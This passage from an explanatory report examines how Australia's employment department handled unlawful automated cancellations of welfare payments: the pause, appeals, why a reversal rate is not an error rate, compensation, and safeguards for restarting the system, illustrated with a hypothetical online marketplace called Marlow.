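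The pause was also too narrow, because it covered only one section of the act. Another 45 people received automatic cancellations under a different section before DEWR paused those too on 24 September. The 2022 amendment had also made reductions of one or two weeks' payment discretionary, but DEWR did not pause those until March 2025.

DEWR made no public announcement in July. On 27 November it briefed the Ombudsman's office and the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), a welfare organisation. ACOSS's *Immediate Action in response to potential illegality of Targeted Compliance Framework* (2024), a letter to the minister, reports that officials had described legal advice that raised concern about the "potential illegality" of the cancellation process. The day after the briefing, the department included a short note in its published statistics. It began contacting the people affected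 on 5 June 2025, eleven months after the pause.

In the meantime, some official letters were wrong. In February 2025, Services Australia was still warning people that their payment might be cancelled after their next failure, although cancellations for that reason had stopped seven months earlier. An organisation that halts an action also has to find every template, guide and web page that describes the action as still in force.

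### How much appeals can reveal

According to the Ombudsman, lawyers found the fault; it did not come to light through an appeal. Appeals can be an excellent way to find errors, because the person affected often knows facts that no reviewer has seen. But that person has to know they can appeal, have the strength to do it, and reach someone who will consider the right question.

The only reason given in the standard cancellation letter that the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined was that the person had no reasonable excuse. Information about review was in small print at the end. The letter was labelled as a notice of a decision under social security law, but it did not explain that the recipient could therefore challenge the decision in a tribunal. The Ombudsman's staff also viewed recordings of four investigations, and in one the officer did not offer the right of review.

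People could not appeal the five demerits or the capability assessment that led to the Penalty Zone, even though the plan that every job seeker agrees to described a right to appeal against providers' decisions that affect payments. Once in the Penalty Zone, people lost access to their payments as soon as a provider reported a failure, so they had to argue their case while short of money.

Even a well-argued appeal might have missed the fault. If a woman appeals because she was ill on the day of her appointment, the reviewer will probably consider her illness, and will uphold the cancellation if the evidence is poor. Neither asks who decided that cancellation was the right response. Appeals work better for errors the person can see, such as a wrong date or someone else's login, than for a missing step inside an agency.

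DEWR could not use challenges to look for patterns either. It could not tell the Ombudsman how many provider decisions people had challenged between July 2022 and July 2024, or how complaints about providers had ended, because its records did not allow reliable counts. People lodged 11,652 complaints in that period, 94% of them about providers. The department could count these complaints and sort them by subject, but it could not check which were justified.

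### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose Marlow suspends 1,000 sellers, 50 of them wrongly. Ten of the 50 appeal, and seven win. Of the 950 correctly suspended sellers, 38 appeal and three win.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate, the share of appealed suspensions that Marlow undoes | 10 ÷ 48 | 21% |
| Share of all suspensions that Marlow undoes | 10 ÷ 1,000 | 1% |
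| Share of suspensions that were wrong | 50 ÷ 1,000 | 5% |
| Share of wrongful suspensions that appeals corrected | 7 ÷ 50 | 14% |

The true error rate is 5%, but nobody can calculate it from the appeals alone. Marlow could publish the 1% as evidence of accuracy, while a critic could use the 21% to argue that Marlow was careless.

The reversal rate can also fall while the errors continue. Suppose Marlow moves the appeal form behind a login that many suspended sellers can't use. Only four of the wrongly suspended sellers now appeal, and three win. The fraudsters, who have more practice with such obstacles, appeal as before. Marlow reverses six of 42 suspensions, or 14%. The classifier and the reviewers are no better, and four more innocent sellers have lost their accounts for good.

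Missed deadlines distort the figure in both directions. If Marlow misses the deadline for sending its file to an outside dispute body, and the body then decides for the seller, the reversal doesn't show whether the seller committed fraud. If an honest seller misses the deadline for uploading her identity card, Marlow may record the suspension as upheld, much as Michigan's system recorded fraud when people did not answer its questionnaire. A useful report on appeals would separate cases decided on the evidence from cases that ended because someone failed to respond. It would also give the number of enforcement actions, so readers can see how few people appealed.

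The Australian figures illustrate how much depends on the meaning of "error". Services Australia investigated failures in the Penalty Zone whether or not the person appealed, so its 27% does not depend on who was willing to complain. But the reasons for rejecting a failure varied:

| Officers' reason | Share of rejected failures |
|---|---|
| A medical condition prevented the person from complying | 21% |
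| The person was confused about the requirement | 21% |
| Major personal crisis | 10% |
| Caring duties or bereavement | 9% |
| The provider reported the failure incorrectly, or transport broke down unexpectedly | 8% |
| There was no failure, for example because the person attended on time or never received proper notice | 7% |
| All other reasons | 24% |

The error rate is about 2% of all reported failures (0.27 × 0.07, using the 7% row) if an error means only that no failure took place, and 27% if it means that the person did not deserve a penalty. An engineer repairing the reporting software needs the narrower figure, while someone deciding whether to suspend payments before an investigation needs the broader one. The 2% is approximate because the reasons cover a slightly shorter period than the 27%.

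These figures also show the value of speaking to people before imposing a penalty. In the third quarter of 2024, Services Australia carried out 3,820 capability assessments and found that 51% of the people could not meet the requirements their providers had set. In about 60% of those cases, the main reason was information the person had newly disclosed. The Ombudsman observed that providers' notes were often minimal and generic, and that the result depended most on how well people could explain their circumstances. People who struggled to do this were therefore at a disadvantage even when someone spoke to them first.

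Marlow can get some of the same benefit by calling 50 randomly chosen sellers who did not appeal and asking what happened. The calls reach people who gave up on the form or never saw the notice. Some fraudsters will lie, so a reviewer still has to check each story against the login history.

When Marlow reinstates a seller on appeal, staff should also ask whether the same error affected other sellers. A reviewer's misreading of a message may affect only one case, but if the account service used an outdated approval, other sellers have probably lost their accounts in the same way, and one appeal is enough reason to search for them. Staff can record the cause of each reversal in a few words if the form allows more than "upheld" or "overturned".

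### Pausing the action and finding everyone affected

Once an organisation suspects a fault that affects many people, it should stop the action that causes the harm. The pause has to cover every route and rule that could share the defect, which DEWR's did not. The pause also needs testing, since DEWR was still holding back cancellations manually more than a year later. A daily count of new cancellations, with an alarm for anything above zero, would reveal within a day any that got past the pause. Marlow can use the same count after halting its suspensions.

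The organisation then has to search its records for everyone the fault may have affected, including people who never complained and people who have left. DEWR could do this for the cancellations for persistent failures because it knew which section of the act and which dates were involved. It did not publish a total until February 2025.

The search should extend to similar decisions. DEWR has since acknowledged further affected groups. According to its *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*, people who lost payments for refusing or leaving a job between April 2022 and the end of 2025 may be eligible for compensation if the decision-maker may not have used appropriate discretion. The page also covers people who lost payments, as far back as December 2020, for not reconnecting with their provider, because the system generally cancelled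 their payments too early. It does not list the reductions of one or two weeks.

These groups may be far larger than the original 964. The Commonwealth Ombudsman cites a September 2025 *Guardian* article whose headline gives a figure of more than 300,000 people with illegally cancelled payments. The figure is the newspaper's and not a finding of the Ombudsman, but it suggests that the fault that led to the investigation caused only a small part of the damage.

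### Restoring what people lost

Restoring someone's position means undoing all the effects of the action. If Marlow reopens the camera seller's account, it should also release her money, put her genuine listings back and withdraw any fraud warning it sent to the payment provider. It should remove the suspension from her history too, because the classifier may otherwise treat her as a repeat offender. Similarly, under the Australian rules, a person who returns after a cancellation starts again in the Penalty Zone, so an agency that repays the money without correcting the record leaves her closer to the next penalty than she should be.

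DEWR reviewed each of the 985 cancellations itself. It decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an officer had used the discretion lawfully, because the compensation scheme requires proof of actual loss. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended 651 payments totalling A$936,124.80, and 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80. The average payment received was about A$1,445, close to the A$1,430 that a job seeker with a partner received in four weeks at the 2025 rate, so it covered little more than the missing benefit.

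The Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable. Even if an officer might lawfully have cancelled a payment, the actual cancellation was unlawful and had immediate consequences. People who wanted compensation for other losses, such as a penalty for a missed bill, had to make another claim and find records up to three years old. DEWR did not give the date of the cancellation in its opening letter or the amount people would receive in its final letter.

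DEWR's position has some logic, because public compensation normally goes to people who have suffered a loss. But the department had to guess, from files not prepared for that purpose, how an officer would have used a discretion that no officer had used. It would have been simpler to repay everyone for the lost weeks and examine only the additional claims individually. At the same average, 985 repayments would have come to about A$1.4 million, roughly half a million more than DEWR recommended. The government might have needed a different legal basis for this rule, but several hundred people would not have had to prove that they had deserved leniency years earlier.

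In December 2025 the government announced money for repairs and further compensation. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report linking stigma* (2026) puts the amount at A$44 million, most of it for human decision-makers. DEWR promised in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that officers would consider matters such as family violence and the risk of homelessness before reducing or cancelling a payment for a missed obligation.

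In October 2026, the department began inviting people in the larger groups to claim compensation. DEWR's *Principles of compensation* addresses several of the Ombudsman's criticisms. The invitation is to state the reason for the cancellation and when it happened, people can claim for all their losses at once, and the department sends an invitation if it is unsure whether someone is eligible. A written statement will usually be enough to claim the missing benefit, and claims for up to A$250 in other financial losses need little evidence.

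The new process still depends on people applying. DEWR emails the invitations, and some people will have changed their address, will distrust the message or will be unable to face the form. DEWR could estimate how many valid claims it is missing by telephoning a random sample of people who did not reply. If most of them have a valid claim, it should pay without waiting for an application wherever its own records are sufficient.

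### Restarting with a test for the old fault

In his August 2026 *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan, the head of the department, made restarting the paused decisions conditional on assurance work and system testing. He kept the provision behind the original 985 cancellations paused until the department had put human decision-making in place.

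On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed cancellations for not reconnecting within four weeks and suspensions for refusing work. It expects to resume the rest of the framework in early 2027. It had consulted the public on a draft of the Digital Protections Framework in September 2026, more than four years after Parliament required one.

Restarting in stages is sensible because a new fault then affects fewer people. The planned human decision-makers will also need testing, because they could select "cancel" as automatically as the software did. DEWR could plant the case from the 2022 memorandum, in which a person missed a morning appointment and came in the afternoon, and count how many officers choose not to cancel.

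The last repair is a regression test, which recreates the conditions of an old fault whenever the software changes. For the missing decision, the tester records that there is no reasonable excuse, chooses not to cancel the payment, and checks that the money arrives on the next payment day. The test should also note the provision it is based on, in case the wording changes again. DEWR needs such tests for the errors it has already fixed, because its repairs to two earlier faults caused the one that produced 99 wrong penalties.
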